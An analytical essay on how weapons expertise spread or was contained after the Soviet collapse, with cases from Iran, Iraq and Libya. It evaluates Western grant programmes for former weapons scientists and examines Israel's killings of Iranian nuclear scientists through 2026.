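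Her article dates from 2007 and covers only nuclear weapons. It also cannot rule out secret recruitment on a small scale. If 2,000 people from a closed programme had skills worth buying and 99.8% of them refused every offer, the other four would barely affect emigration figures, and outsiders might not learn about them for many years.

### Why so few went

Attachment to home partly explains why specialists refused foreign offers. Gröttrup twice turned down work in the United States, the second time after seven years in Russia. A specialist in his fifties with a flat, a pension and grandchildren in the same town had similar reasons to refuse, whatever the salary. But many Soviet scientists did emigrate, so their reluctance depended on the destination. A physicist who could move to Germany, Israel or California was unlikely to choose Pyongyang. Researchers have surveyed former weapons scientists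 about this directly, but answers about a hypothetical offer may be a poor guide to how people would respond to a real one.

Surveillance stopped the missile group, but only at the airport, after a recruiter had apparently been able to approach staff at a secret bureau for months. Monitoring was therefore not tight, and it was weaker still for specialists who had retired or lived in one of the other new republics.

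Western grants, the explanation Western governments prefer, probably helped some people to stay, but they cannot explain why the exodus did not happen in 1992 and 1993, when pay was collapsing and controls were confused. The main international centre for funding this work in Moscow did not start making grants until 1994. Scientists may have waited during those two years because they had heard that help was coming.

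Weak demand for foreign specialists seems to deserve more attention than it got at the time. As Ouagrham-Gormley argued about biologists, a specialist without his old team and its managers is much less useful than his reputation suggests. He may not speak the language, and his methods may depend on instruments the new laboratory lacks. He is also a security risk. The Soviet Union kept its captive Germans under guard and still thought it too dangerous to let them see its weapons work. A government hiding a programme from inspectors has at least as much reason to be wary of a foreigner who might change his mind and go home.

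Weak demand and the appeal of Western countries explain most of the recruitment record, but neither would prevent a recruiter from hiring a single specialist to solve a specific problem.

### Vyacheslav Danilenko in Iran

The best-known exception is Vyacheslav Danilenko, an explosives specialist who spent much of his career at a Soviet nuclear weapons centre. By the 1990s he was living in Ukraine and trying to run a business making tiny industrial diamonds with explosives. The Institute for Science and International Security reported in 2011 that he had approached the Iranian embassy himself, looking for customers.

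Iran has confirmed that a foreign expert was in the country between 1996 and 2001 and says that he worked on nanodiamonds. *Shock Wave Generator for Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Albright and Heinonen, 2019) calls his help "key", but also quotes the IAEA's more cautious wording, that Iran "could have benefitted" from his knowledge of a technology used in weapons. The paper relies on the archive that Israel seized, which is good evidence that Iran had a shock wave generator project but less direct evidence of what the expert, Danilenko, taught anyone.

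After newspapers identified Danilenko in November 2011, he told the Russian daily Kommersant that he was not a nuclear physicist and had not founded Iran's nuclear programme. Both statements are true, as far as anyone knows, but the serious suspicions about him concerned explosives. The IAEA reported that its inspectors had met the expert, who confirmed that he had been in Iran, and that he had lectured there on the physics of explosions.

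The diamond business and the suspected weapons help are compatible because they draw on the same skills. Danilenko could have taught a course on explosions in good faith to students whose employers had another use for it, or he could have known what those employers wanted. The public evidence does not show which.

Iranian staff appear to have done much of the work without him, using whatever he had taught them. In the archive's schedule, the relevant project began in May 2000, about four years after he arrived, and was due to finish in July 2003, about two years after he left, although some of the work may have started before the official date. The Iranians had explosives factories, university physicists and a well-funded organisation, and they needed help with one difficult part.

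Dennis cites the political scientist Sharon Weiner's observation that the American programmes to employ former weapons scientists were meant to prevent cases like Danilenko's, but seem to have missed him. He was hard for them to find because he had left the weapons centre before the Soviet Union collapsed, lived in a different country from the centre and described himself as a businessman.

### Former Iraqi specialists and Islamic State

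Armed groups have fewer resources than states, but some will accept a much cruder weapon. The Iraq Survey Group described an insurgent network that tried to make chemical weapons in Baghdad from late 2003. The network had money and materials but had recruited an inexperienced chemist, and its attempts failed before American forces raided the laboratory.

Islamic State had more success a decade later, after it captured Mosul, Iraq's second city, in June 2014 and gained university laboratories, factories and a population that included many trained scientists. UNITAD, a United Nations team that investigated the group's crimes in Iraq until 2024, found that the group had run an organised chemical weapons programme and tested substances on prisoners. A separate inquiry by the UN and the international chemical weapons inspectorate concluded that the group had carried out a chemical attack on the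 Syrian town of Marea in August 2015.

If the American military is right, one participant came from Saddam Hussein's programme. US Central Command announced that an air strike in January 2015 had killed a chemical weapons engineer known as Abu Malik. It said that he had worked at Iraq's main chemical weapons plant and had joined al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch, the forerunner of Islamic State, in 2005. On that account, he had been available to insurgents for nearly ten years before his skills produced much that outsiders could see, and in those years the group had no city in which to work.

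The attack on Marea came seven months after Abu Malik's death, which suggests that by then he mattered less than the organisation around him. Either he had already passed on what the others needed, or they could manage without him.

Official descriptions of these men may be unreliable. American forces captured Sulayman al-Afari in 2016, and officials told reporters that he was a chemical weapons expert from Saddam's military industries. When the Washington Post interviewed him in a Kurdish prison in 2019, he described himself as a geologist who had held a civilian post in the industry ministry. He said that soon after Islamic State took Mosul, it asked him to help with supplies for its chemical weapons, and that he agreed because he wanted to keep his job. A Kurdish court had sentenced him to death, so he had a motive to play down his expertise, but intelligence officials had been wrong before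 about who in Iraq was a weapons scientist.

If his account is accurate, he was an ordinary government employee who kept working for whoever controlled the ministry. Counting him as a recruit from the old weapons programme would exaggerate how many of its specialists joined the group. Very few such specialists appear in the public record, although Iraq had employed far more people in chemical weapons work and many of them lost their livelihoods after 2003.

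### When a few recruits are enough

Libya, by contrast, had equipment but perhaps not the specialists to use it. Khan's network, partly through its South African suppliers, sold Libya weapon designs and much of an enrichment plant. When Libya gave up the programme in December 2003, much of the equipment was still in crates. Dennis finds it "entirely unclear" who in the country could have used such a system, and recalls that Muammar Gaddafi had also bought advanced conventional weapons that nobody in his armed forces could operate.

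The comparison with Islamic State is imperfect, because a crude chemical weapon is far easier to make than a nuclear one. Libya and Iran are a closer match, since both dealt with the Khan network. Iran could give foreign advice and equipment to people who already understood most of the problem, and it went on to enrich uranium. Libya had money, drawings and a supplier willing to sell nearly everything. A foreign specialist could have explained to the Libyans what they had bought, but he would have needed hundreds of trained colleagues to do much with it.

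## Paying former weapons scientists to do civilian work

Foreign recruiters could tempt Soviet weapons specialists mainly because the specialists had lost most of their pay. In the early 1990s, Western governments decided to compete by paying the specialists to do civilian research at home. The payments were part of a wider aid effort known as Nunn–Lugar, after the two American senators who championed it. The Arms Control Association explains that other parts of the effort helped Russia destroy weapons and secure dangerous materials.

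The best-known organisation paying former weapons scientists to do civilian work was the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up in 1992.

### From a proposal to a bank account

To get a grant, former weapons scientists had to form a team, propose a civilian project and get more than one government to approve it. According to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a team first sent its proposal through its institute to its own government, which could veto the project and had to certify which members were senior weapons scientists. American officials could not check these certificates independently. Four biological institutes under the Russian defence ministry never submitted a proposal, so the grants did not reach their staff.

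The centre then passed the proposal to the funding governments, and each made its own decision. American officials reviewed about 1,000 proposals a year from the Moscow centre and its sister centre in Ukraine. They checked each one against US foreign policy and asked two or three outside scientists whether the research was worth doing. They advised against funding teams in which fewer than half the scientists were former senior weapons scientists. They also looked for hidden military uses, and rejected a rocket for launching several satellites at once because the same technology could have launched several warheads. The centre's governing board gave formal approval.

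Once a project began, the centre sent each person's pay straight to a personal bank account, free of tax. The institute received equipment and up to 10% of the project's cost for overheads such as heating. Senior scientists averaged $20 to $22 a day, while the average Russian worker earned about $4. Someone who did 95 days of project work, or about four and a half months, would have earned roughly $2,000, twice what the average worker made in a year.

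The centre's staff, most of them Russian, monitored progress, and the US Defense Department audited the accounts and the technical work. GAO reviewed 35 projects at nine institutes in Russia and Ukraine and found that both centres were following their procedures. But the project agreements gave auditors no right to ask what the scientists did with the rest of their time. In 2000, three quarters of the senior scientists spent four and a half months or less on American-funded projects, and some spent only a few days. A scientist could have done weapons work at the same institute for the rest of the year without breaking any rule the auditors could enforce.

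By the end of 2000 the United States had funded 590 projects, which employed about 9,700 senior scientists. Estimates of how many such scientists the Soviet Union left behind ranged from 30,000 to 75,000, so the grants reached between 13% and 32% of them.

### Ukraine, the closed cities and the search for companies

The Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, which began funding projects in 1995, worked in much the same way as the center in Moscow. It was smaller and depended more on the United States, which supplied about 72% of its project money, compared with 45% of the Moscow center's.

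Kyiv Post's *Program aims to reduce terrorist threat by funding former weapons scientists* describes a solar energy department run by Vladislav Pasichny, who had once researched heat-resistant coatings for rockets. He thought the department would have disappeared without a grant in 1997. His salary of $85 a month was the highest in the department, and his institute had already shrunk from 4,500 staff to 1,600. In Kharkiv, a department that had made protective coatings for bombs was using a similar material for surgical scalpels.

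The centre's director, Leo Owsiacki, estimated that it reached a third of Ukraine's former weapons scientists, that another third had moved to the West, changed fields or died, and that the rest got by somehow. He had heard of nobody who had gone abroad to work on weapons, but the director of a grants office would be unlikely to hear of such cases.

Research grants are temporary, so the US Department of Energy tried to find scientists permanent jobs in business. Its Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention began in 1994 with joint research between American and former Soviet laboratories, and later required an American company to share the cost of each project. The department's Nuclear Cities Initiative ran from 1998 until its agreement with Russia expired in September 2006. It tried to create civilian jobs in the closed cities where Russia designed and made nuclear weapons.

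Closed cities were unattractive places to invest. The Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel explained in *US Research Grants Are Critical to Former Soviet Weapons Scientists* (Physics Today, 2003) that an ordinary visitor had to give 45 days' notice and could still be turned away, so an investor might never see what he had paid for. Thomas Neff of MIT added that companies feared someone would seize their property or steal their ideas.

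Britain ran a smaller scheme, the Closed Nuclear Cities Partnership, which it later renamed and extended to nuclear institutes in six other former Soviet states. The scheme gave investment grants to civilian businesses, trained staff and helped to find British partners. The UK government's *Global Threat Reduction Programme* describes a company in Zheleznogorsk that created 71 jobs making heating units and filled 42 of them with former employees of the city's plutonium plant. The scheme's target was up to 3,000 lasting jobs by 2012, at least 55% of them for former nuclear weapons staff.

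| Programme | Method | Spending | People or jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow centre | Research grants to individuals | $283 million on projects, 1994 to March 2001 | Over 50,000 people by 2003, including the Ukrainian centre |
| Ukrainian centre | Research grants to individuals | $45 million on projects, to March 2001 | 11,000 people in its first five years or so |
| Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention | Grants, later with an American business partner | About $309 million, 1994 to 2007 | 16,770 people and 2,790 jobs, by the Energy Department's count |
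| Nuclear Cities Initiative | Civilian jobs in closed cities | About $16 million by the end of 2000 | Uncertain |
| British partnership | Investment grants and training | Uncertain | Up to 3,000 jobs planned |

The headcounts include technicians, junior staff and people who had never worked on weapons. Someone who worked for a week counts the same as someone who worked for three years.

### Would a grant change a scientist's mind?

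For years, officials had little evidence that the payments affected scientists' decisions. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* testimony of November 2001 attributed this to Russian restrictions on access and the difficulty of knowing how aid affects a scientist's motives.

In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Deborah Ball, an analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist, surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12% had applied without success and 38% had never applied.

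About a fifth of the scientists surveyed said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Syria. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a 2004 lecture by Ball, gives the share as 12% among those with Western grants and 25% among the rest. These figures average 18.5%, slightly below the 21% Ball gave for the whole sample, so she may have adjusted some of the figures for other differences between the groups.

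With about 300 people in each group, a gap of 13 points is unlikely to be due to chance. But grant winners may have differed from the others before they received any money. They had chosen to apply to Western funders, and many probably had foreign colleagues and better prospects of a job in Germany or the United States. In a conference paper, also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, Ball and Gerber reported that grants from Russian sources had no such effect. This is evidence against the idea that good scientists both win grants and refuse dubious offers, but Western contacts could still have had an effect. The fairest comparison would be with the 72 or so people who had applied for Western grants without success, but in the lecture Ball grouped them with people who had never applied.

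Russia's atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes, so the survey left out most nuclear weapons designers. Among the people it did cover, those with experience of weapons research were as willing to go as their colleagues, which is some reason to think the results apply more widely. The State Department paid for the survey to evaluate its own grants. Livermore, Ball's employer, also managed projects of this kind for the Energy Department.

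Hardly any weapons scientists are known to have gone to these countries, so even the 25% may be a better measure of how unhappy people were than of what they would have done.

Older scientists were less willing to go. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, a second paper from the same survey, reports that younger scientists were more likely to hold individualistic views of their responsibilities. The grant programmes concentrated on older scientists, who knew the most about weapons but seem to have been the least inclined to sell that knowledge.

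### What $500 did

The economist Ina Ganguli avoided the selection problem in *Saving Soviet Science* (2017) by studying emergency grants that the financier George Soros's foundation gave to more than 28,000 scientists. In 1993 the foundation offered $500, about a year's salary, to basic researchers who had published at least three papers in leading journals since 1988. Every applicant who met this condition and a few simpler ones, such as a low income, received the money.

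The grant requires three papers published in 1988 or later. A physicist with three recent papers qualifies if the oldest came out in 1988, but gets nothing if it came out in 1987. Two physicists on either side of that cutoff are probably about equally good, so any later difference between them, across many such pairs, is likely to come from the grant.

Ganguli (2011), in *Saving Soviet Science*, an earlier version of the study, shows the calculation. Scientists just above the line were only about 15 percentage points more likely to get a grant than those just below it, partly because many eligible people never applied. They published about 0.4 more papers each between 1994 and 1997. If the grants caused all of that difference, the effect on each person who got one because of the rule was:

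0.4 / 0.15 ≈ 2.7 papers

Her full model gives a smaller estimate of 1.9 extra papers. Scientists just below the line published 1.7, so the grant roughly doubled output. It also raised the share still publishing between 1998 and 2002 by 40 percentage points, from about half. That is a surprisingly large effect for $500. Dividing by a number as small as 0.15 magnifies any error, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

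The money kept people in science mainly outside Moscow, where they had fewer other sources of income. In Moscow, it seems to have reduced emigration instead. The foundation gave another $1,000 to the research teams of the top scientists, which appears to have made emigration easier, probably because team leaders who kept publishing remained attractive to foreign universities. Governments that want scientists to stay should therefore be careful about what their grants pay for.

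Ganguli studied basic researchers, most of whom had no weapons knowledge to share. She counted someone as having stayed in science if they published at least one paper in the period, so a physicist who opened a shop and one who joined a secret weapons laboratory would both count as having left. Her results are good evidence that small payments can keep scientists practising during a collapse, but they cannot show whether the payments kept anyone from selling secrets.

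### Who received the money

GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined payment records from 97 projects in the Energy Department's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention. Of the 6,453 people paid, 54% had claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction, and they received about $10.1 million of the $25.1 million in pay. Fifteen percent, who may include some of the same people, were born in 1970 or later and were probably too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. One project listed 27 people in its proposal and eventually paid 152. An American laboratory official was confident that another project employed former biological weapons scientists, but the project's Russian leader told the auditors that his institute had never worked on biological weapons.

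Energy Department and laboratory officials said that some participants were under orders not to discuss their weapons work, and three laboratory officials said that Russian law forbade them to ask. If so, the 54% figure is too high, because it depends on what people were willing to declare on a form that their director and a ministry would see. GAO answered that nobody had stopped the scientists on one disputed project from declaring their backgrounds. The auditors had chosen 207 of the programme's 929 projects by judgement, not at random, and could get or reconstruct payment records for only 97 of them.

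Some members of a research team will never have worked on weapons, since somebody has to run the instruments. But the department's guidance required at least 60% of each team to have relevant experience from before 1991, and 58 of the 97 projects fell short. Even allowing for some reluctance to fill in the forms honestly, the department could not show that it was paying the right people.

A more serious charge was that the grants were helping weapons institutes survive. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes that GAO visited said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. Bellona reported that John Dingell, a senior congressman, asked whether the programme had "perversely funded a younger generation" of weapons scientists. The department had faced this charge before. In 1999 one of its officials denied that American aid was subsidising Russian weapons work, according to the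 Jamestown Foundation. Congress then barred the programme from paying anyone still working on chemical or biological weapons or the missiles to deliver them. As GAO describes it, this part of the ban did not mention people still working on nuclear weapons.

Some supporters agreed that the grants were a subsidy. Neff told Physics Today that the nuclear cities moved people they could not pay onto the grants, which reduced the strain on the Russian budget. Von Hippel thought it fair to call the scheme a welfare programme but considered it critically important, because the atomic energy ministry was keeping surplus scientists on its payroll for fear of destabilising the cities.

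How damaging the subsidy was depends on the danger being considered. Keeping a Russian institute solvent is useful if the worry is that its staff will leave for North Korea, even if some of them spend half the year on Russian weapons, but harmful if the worry is Russia's own arsenal. Western governments in the 1990s were mostly worried about scientists leaving, and given the state of the Russian economy, I think that was the more urgent danger.

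### Jobs that were hard to find

The audit found problems with the Energy Department's claim to have helped create 2,790 lasting private jobs. Nearly a third of them were part-time. One institute had reported 350 jobs but could account for no more than 160. A reactor fuel project had supposedly created another 510, but over 400 of these depended on a separate Energy Department contract, and by the time of the audit only about a dozen people still worked on it. One company had estimated its jobs by dividing what it spent in Russia and Ukraine by an average engineer's salary.

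The department accepted most of GAO's recommendations. Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008) reports that the department agreed to measure job creation better and document scientists' backgrounds more rigorously, but rejected the call to reconsider whether the programme was needed. The department argued that Russia's economic recovery had been uneven and that some institutes remained vulnerable.

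Other institutes clearly did not need the money. One in Ukraine had just completed a $500,000 renovation, with a marble foyer and a fine art collection. The department was also funding 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department considered able to manage without help. Yet scientists at nine institutes said their pay had arrived between three months and a year late, even though it was meant to help people who might be desperate.

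### When employment keeps dangerous skills alive

Preventing unemployment and reducing weapons skill are different aims. Andrew Hood, who coordinated the science centres programme at the State Department, told Physics Today, "We’re trying to keep these former Soviet scientists sitting where they are". Scientists who stay in their laboratories and do related research are less likely to need a foreign employer, but they also keep their skills in practice.

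Many scientists lost their skills without government intervention. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, observes that few had sold secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. For those who left, *a* in the decay model fell to roughly zero.

The model can show how the two aims conflict. In this example, one former specialist becomes a market trader, while another lives on research grants that renew 15 points of his skill every year. Both lose 30% of their skill each year, as before. We then multiply each man's remaining skill by the chance that he would consider working for a hostile state, using the 25% and 12% from Ball's lecture. This generously assumes that grants explain the whole difference between those figures.

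| Years after closure | Trader's skill | Grant holder's skill | Trader's risk score | Grant holder's risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 25.0 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 70 | 85 | 17.5 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 34 | 67 | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 17 | 58 | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 3 | 51 | 0.7 | 6.2 |

At first the grant halves the risk. After a little over three years, the trader becomes the safer of the two because he has forgotten so much, and after ten years the grant holder's risk score is almost nine times as high as the trader's. The timing depends on how quickly the skill fades. If it fades by only 5% a year and grants eventually preserve half of it, the trader takes about 22 years to become the safer one.

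The skill figures are invented, and the model leaves out some dangers. A trader with old drawings in his flat can sell them even if he has forgotten how to do the work. Scientists can also pass on secrets without emigrating, and according to a National Academies Press study of the Moscow centre, one or two people like Klaus Fuchs could do serious damage. The model supports generous help in the first few years and a plan for ending it, but given these dangers it doesn't justify leaving people destitute. GAO found that, thirteen years on, the Energy Department still had no plan for ending its help.

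A well-paid job in an unrelated trade would serve both aims, since the specialist would have an income while his old skills faded. The heating company in Zheleznogorsk came close to this for the plutonium workers it hired. But such jobs are much harder to create than research grants, and scientists may not want them. Ball's respondents liked grants and foreign colleagues but disliked the new emphasis on applied work. Directors also wanted to keep their departments together, and funders needed projects that could start quickly. Most of the money therefore went to research that suited the skills people already had.

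A grant also does not stop a scientist from teaching foreign students, the route that Carrigan thought governments had neglected. In July 1998, for example, the Russian government closed a course for Iranians at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds (Parrish and Robinson, 2000).

### Iraq and Libya

In 2004 the Energy Department extended its programme to Iraq and Libya at the State Department's request. Officials later told GAO that they had wanted to keep the programme relevant, which suggests that they were now looking for scientists to help as well as helping those who came to them.

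In Iraq, the department had spent about $2.7 million by May 2007 and approved 29 projects, including research on radon exposure and salt-tolerant wheat. The projects were short because the country was dangerous, and most had no commercial prospects. For a while, they could give a scientist an income and a respectable reason to stay in touch with Americans, but they were unlikely to lead to a new career.

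Libya had about 200 scientists whom American officials considered a risk. Its government promised to go on paying them, so the department concentrated on converting facilities, and helped staff at the Tajura nuclear research centre move into seawater desalination. By May 2007 it had spent about $934,000, of which 97% went to its own laboratories in the United States. It spent the other $24,000 or so in Libya, about $120 for each of the 200 scientists. The scientists relied mainly on the Libyan government for their jobs, and that arrangement ended when the government fell in 2011.

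### Russia leaves the Moscow centre

By the mid-2000s Russia no longer wanted to be treated as a country in need of help. In 2006 the deputy head of its atomic energy agency said it would be easier for Russia to pay for its own nuclear security. The following year another senior official told GAO Russian scientists no longer posed a risk. In 2010 President Medvedev ordered Russia to withdraw from the International Science and Technology Center, and the Moscow office closed in 2015. The centre moved to Kazakhstan, and Western governments could no longer use it to stay in contact with the Russian scientists they had created it for.

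The two centres still exist in 2026, but neither mainly provides emergency pay to Soviet weapons designers, most of whom have retired or died. The centre in Kazakhstan supports research and training on nuclear, biological and chemical security, largely in Central Asia and the Caucasus. The Ukrainian centre remains in Kyiv and has kept supporting scientists during the war with Russia. In January 2026 President Trump included it in a list of 66 international organisations that the United States would leave, although the American government had originally paid for most of its projects.

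## Killing specialists to destroy knowledge: Iran, 2010 to 2026

Israel tried to destroy Iran's weapons knowledge by killing the people who had it, whereas Western governments had paid Soviet weapons scientists not to share theirs. Many of the Iranians killed had worked on the Amad Plan, a weapons programme that Iran disbanded in 2003 while keeping its staff.

### From single attacks to a wartime campaign

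In January 2010 a bomb in Tehran killed Masoud Alimohammadi, a physicist who had attended the 2003 meetings on breaking up the Amad Plan. One morning that November, attackers on motorcycles killed Majid Shahriari and wounded Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani. Gunmen shot Darioush Rezaeinejad, an electrical engineer, in July 2011. Six months later a bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, who worked at the Natanz enrichment plant. Iran blamed Israel, which did not claim the attacks.

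The next well-known killing came nearly nine years later, in November 2020, when Mohsen Fakhrizadeh died in an ambush east of Tehran. He had led the Amad Plan and then founded its successor, SPND. The Institute for Science and International Security counts six scientists killed before 2025 and describes the attacks as relatively isolated.

In June 2025 Israel killed more Iranian nuclear scientists in twelve days than in the previous fifteen years, many of them on the first night of the war. It also published their names.

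The war that began on 28 February 2026 widened the campaign. Its first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the head of SPND, Jabal Amelian. *Before winding down the war*, an April CNN report by Salem and Shalev, describes a later strike that killed nine people, including Ali Fouladvand, who led SPND's research. An Israeli security source told CNN that the targets included scientists, libraries, archives, laboratories and "the ranks that could replace them".

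Mohammad Reza Kia, whose funeral took place in late March, may have been one of them. Salem and Shalev found little about him except a few research papers and that he was a doctoral candidate in nuclear engineering from 2010 to 2017.

A truce in April stopped most of the fighting, and AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026) reports that the two governments announced a deal in June to halt the conflict.

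### Three counts for June 2025

Agahi uses a figure of at least 14 dead scientists, which Reuters reported on 16 June 2025, three days into the war. Israel's list has 11 names. The Institute's total, published a month later, is 19, made up of the 11 on Israel's list and eight more whom Iranian media had named.

The Institute found no evidence linking any of the eight to SPND or the Amad Plan, but there is little public information about them. One was an antenna specialist whose work had military uses, and another had published on subjects relevant to enrichment plants. Sources disagree about whether a third was a 33-year-old AI specialist or an expert in international relations. A fourth, Ali Bekai Karimi, has almost the same name as Ali Bakouei Ketrimi, who is on Israel's list. If they are the same man, the total falls to 18.

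The three figures are compatible because Israel named the people it considered important to a weapons programme, the Institute tried to count every scientist reported dead, and 14 was a minimum from the middle of the war. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* gives a range of 11 to 20, which is probably as exact as the public evidence allows. Israel's 11 are the most useful group for studying the loss of weapons knowledge.

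### Experience, management and succession

Nine of the 11 had worked on the Amad Plan, ten had held university posts, and their average age was 60. Six had expertise in explosives, four in measuring the results of tests and at least three in computer modelling; some belonged to more than one group. Most of the work that gave them their experience had ended more than twenty years earlier.

Six had also been senior managers at SPND. Even at its largest, the weapons effort seems to have been short of managers who understood several parts of the work. In 2000 its main technical committee concluded that Abbasi-Davani had too much to do and should hand some of it to a project manager.

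The average age combines two generations. Eight of the men were about 60 or older, so Iran would probably have lost most of them to retirement within ten years. The other three were in their late forties or early fifties and could have worked for another fifteen years. The killings brought forward a loss that Iran could have planned for, and also removed some of the younger men it might have been planning to rely on.

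One SPND unit, the Shahid Karimi Group, shows how the killings could affect succession. In May 2025 its head was Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber, born in 1974. Akbar Motalebizadeh, eleven years older, had held the post earlier, and Saeed Borji had been one of the group's explosives experts. As a doctoral student, Seddighi Saber had published through a research centre that Borji reportedly ran. Israel killed all three men, so the group lost its head, a predecessor who could have stood in for him, and an older colleague who may have taught him.

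The killing of Shahriari in 2010 had left more people to continue the work. Three of the men on the 2025 list, Abdolhamid Minouchehr, Ahmadreza Zolfaghari and Amir Hossein Feghhi, had written papers with him and stayed in nuclear engineering for another fifteen years. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, citing unnamed officials, says all three also worked for or advised SPND.

Some simple arithmetic shows why a larger campaign could do disproportionate damage. Suppose a programme has ten essential jobs and three people who can do each of them. If each person independently has a probability *p* of being killed, the chance that at least one job has nobody left is:

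1 − (1 − p³)¹⁰

The chance is about 1% when *p* is 10% and about 74% when *p* is 50%. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside Iran knows how many people could do each job. The calculation also assumes that no one can learn a job after its last holder dies, which critics of the killings dispute.

### The case that killing works

The Institute makes the most detailed case for the killings. It argues that a programme's knowledge can be forgotten, lost or suppressed, although it accepts that people often say knowledge cannot be destroyed. The Institute thinks that probably only a few people knew the most recent work and how all its parts were supposed to fit together, because the Iranians feared leaks. This is an inference from the programme's secrecy, though it is consistent with the South African programme, where most staff knew only their own tasks.

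Israel also attacked the records and workplaces that successors would have needed. According to the Institute, it destroyed a copy of the nuclear archive in the basement of a Tehran headquarters, apparently SPND's. Iran may have other copies. SPND had begun to rebuild a site in the capital, but FDD (2026) reports that the 2026 strikes destroyed a laboratory-like building there. Jim Lamson of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a former CIA analyst, told Fox News that his team had identified at least 11 weapons-related sites hit since 2024, including several research universities.

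The third part of the argument is fear. During the 2025 war, Israel used social media to threaten a much larger group of scientists with death if they worked on nuclear weapons, and offered rewards and safety to informants. A physicist considering such work would have to worry about being killed in an air strike and about being informed on by a colleague. Lamson thinks that successors may be less willing to take part, and that the experience of the dead will be hard to replace. The European Council on Foreign Relations also believes that the killings have hampered recruitment and training.

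Israel's ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, argued during the war that losing senior scientists would significantly damage Iran's ability to rebuild. David Albright, the Institute's president, said more carefully in Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". He thought the killings had made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended.

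Israel's account of its next campaign raises doubts about how well fear deterred Iran's scientists. On 3 March 2026 Israeli forces struck a compound outside Tehran and said that a team of scientists had been secretly developing a critical component of a nuclear weapon there (JNS, *Israeli strike hits covert Iranian nuclear site*). If that is true, Iran had found people willing to do the work less than nine months after the killings and threats of June 2025. The public evidence does not confirm Israel's claim, and Salem and Shalev note that US intelligence had seen no evidence of an attempt to build a weapon.

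A bomb nearly killed Abbasi-Davani in 2010, but it apparently did not deter him, because he later offered on television to work on a weapon. However, he was a founder of the programme and a veteran of the Revolutionary Guards, and a young engineer with other job offers might decide differently.

### Replacements and motives

Agahi argues that killing experts may slow technical work for a while but does not destroy the system that trained them or the knowledge they have already passed on. Iran's habit of giving weapons specialists university posts strengthens this argument, because the professors who were killed left many former students, even if few of those students have worked on a weapons project.

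Iranian officials also said that they could replace the dead. One claimed that hundreds of nuclear scientists were ready to take their place, but a government at war would say this whether or not it was true. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, where five of the 11 had been professors, gave a more believable account. He admitted that the loss had left a gap that would take time to close, but said the university could still fill the posts.

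Killing scientists may also make their government want a weapon more. Agahi points out that after Fakhrizadeh's death in November 2020, Iran's parliament passed a law that required more highly enriched uranium, more advanced centrifuges and less international monitoring unless Iran received relief from sanctions. The sanctions condition suggests the killing was at most part of the reason for the law. The law also expanded enrichment, whereas Fakhrizadeh had led research on the weapon, so it cannot show whether his staff managed without him.

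Bunn, a nuclear policy specialist at Harvard, warned in March 2026 that the new war had probably strengthened the belief of Iran's government that it needed a bomb to defend itself. Ynet's *There's no single component* (2026) reported similar views from two former Israeli intelligence officials at a conference in July. Sima Shine, a former head of research at the Mossad, said that the dominant voices in Iran now called nuclear weapons a necessity, though she was not certain that Tehran would build them. Danny Citrinowicz, the former head of military intelligence's Iran branch, thought the strikes had not fundamentally changed Iran's motivation, because its leaders saw a bomb as their best protection against another attack.

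None of them could separate the effect of killing scientists from that of bombing the country and killing its leaders. The 2026 war also removed Khamenei. In the view of US intelligence, his decision to suspend the programme had kept the surviving specialists from building a weapon.

### Delay and lost capability

Iran's programme has been delayed if the country can still do everything it could before, but later, and it has lost capability if nobody left in the country can do some essential task without relearning it. Most published estimates are of time, and they combine the loss of people with damage to factories and the difficulty of reaching buried uranium.

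| Source | Before June 2025 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence, reported in May 2026 | 3 to 6 months to a weapon | About 9 months to a year |
| Institute for Science and International Security, May 2026 | Under 6 months, with a high chance of success | Low chance of success even in 1 to 2 years |
| Nicole Grajewski, Sciences Po, April 2026 | No estimate | 1 to 2 years, if the war stopped |
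| Ephraim Asculai, Institute for National Security Studies, November 2026 | No estimate | Military damage may add only 2 to 3 years |

Slattery, Landay and Banco of Reuters reported on 4 May 2026 that the American estimate had not changed since the previous summer, although the second campaign had by then killed SPND's head and its director of research. Sources said this was because American strikes had concentrated on conventional forces. Eric Brewer, who once led US assessments of the programme, noted that Iran apparently still had all its nuclear material. If uranium is the bottleneck, losing a few more specialists may not change the date.

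The Institute disputed the American estimate a few days later. Vilches Arguello, in *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*, summarises its argument that the estimate did not fit the visible destruction of equipment and sites or the deaths of people needed for the last stages of the work. The two assessments differ partly because the American agencies were estimating how soon Iran could have a weapon, while the Institute also considered how likely it was to work. Inexperienced staff might finish a weapon on time but build one that fails. Grajewski was thinking of a simpler weapon, which would need less of the expertise Iran had lost.

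The killings of individual specialists between 2010 and 2020 offer the best chance of isolating the effect of losing people, because the attackers left the workplaces standing. The Institute, which supports the view that the 2025 killings did lasting damage, says the earlier losses were disruptive in the short term but manageable in the long term. Even this evidence is uncertain, because the IAEA found no credible signs of weapons research after 2009, so there may have been little work for the deaths to disrupt.

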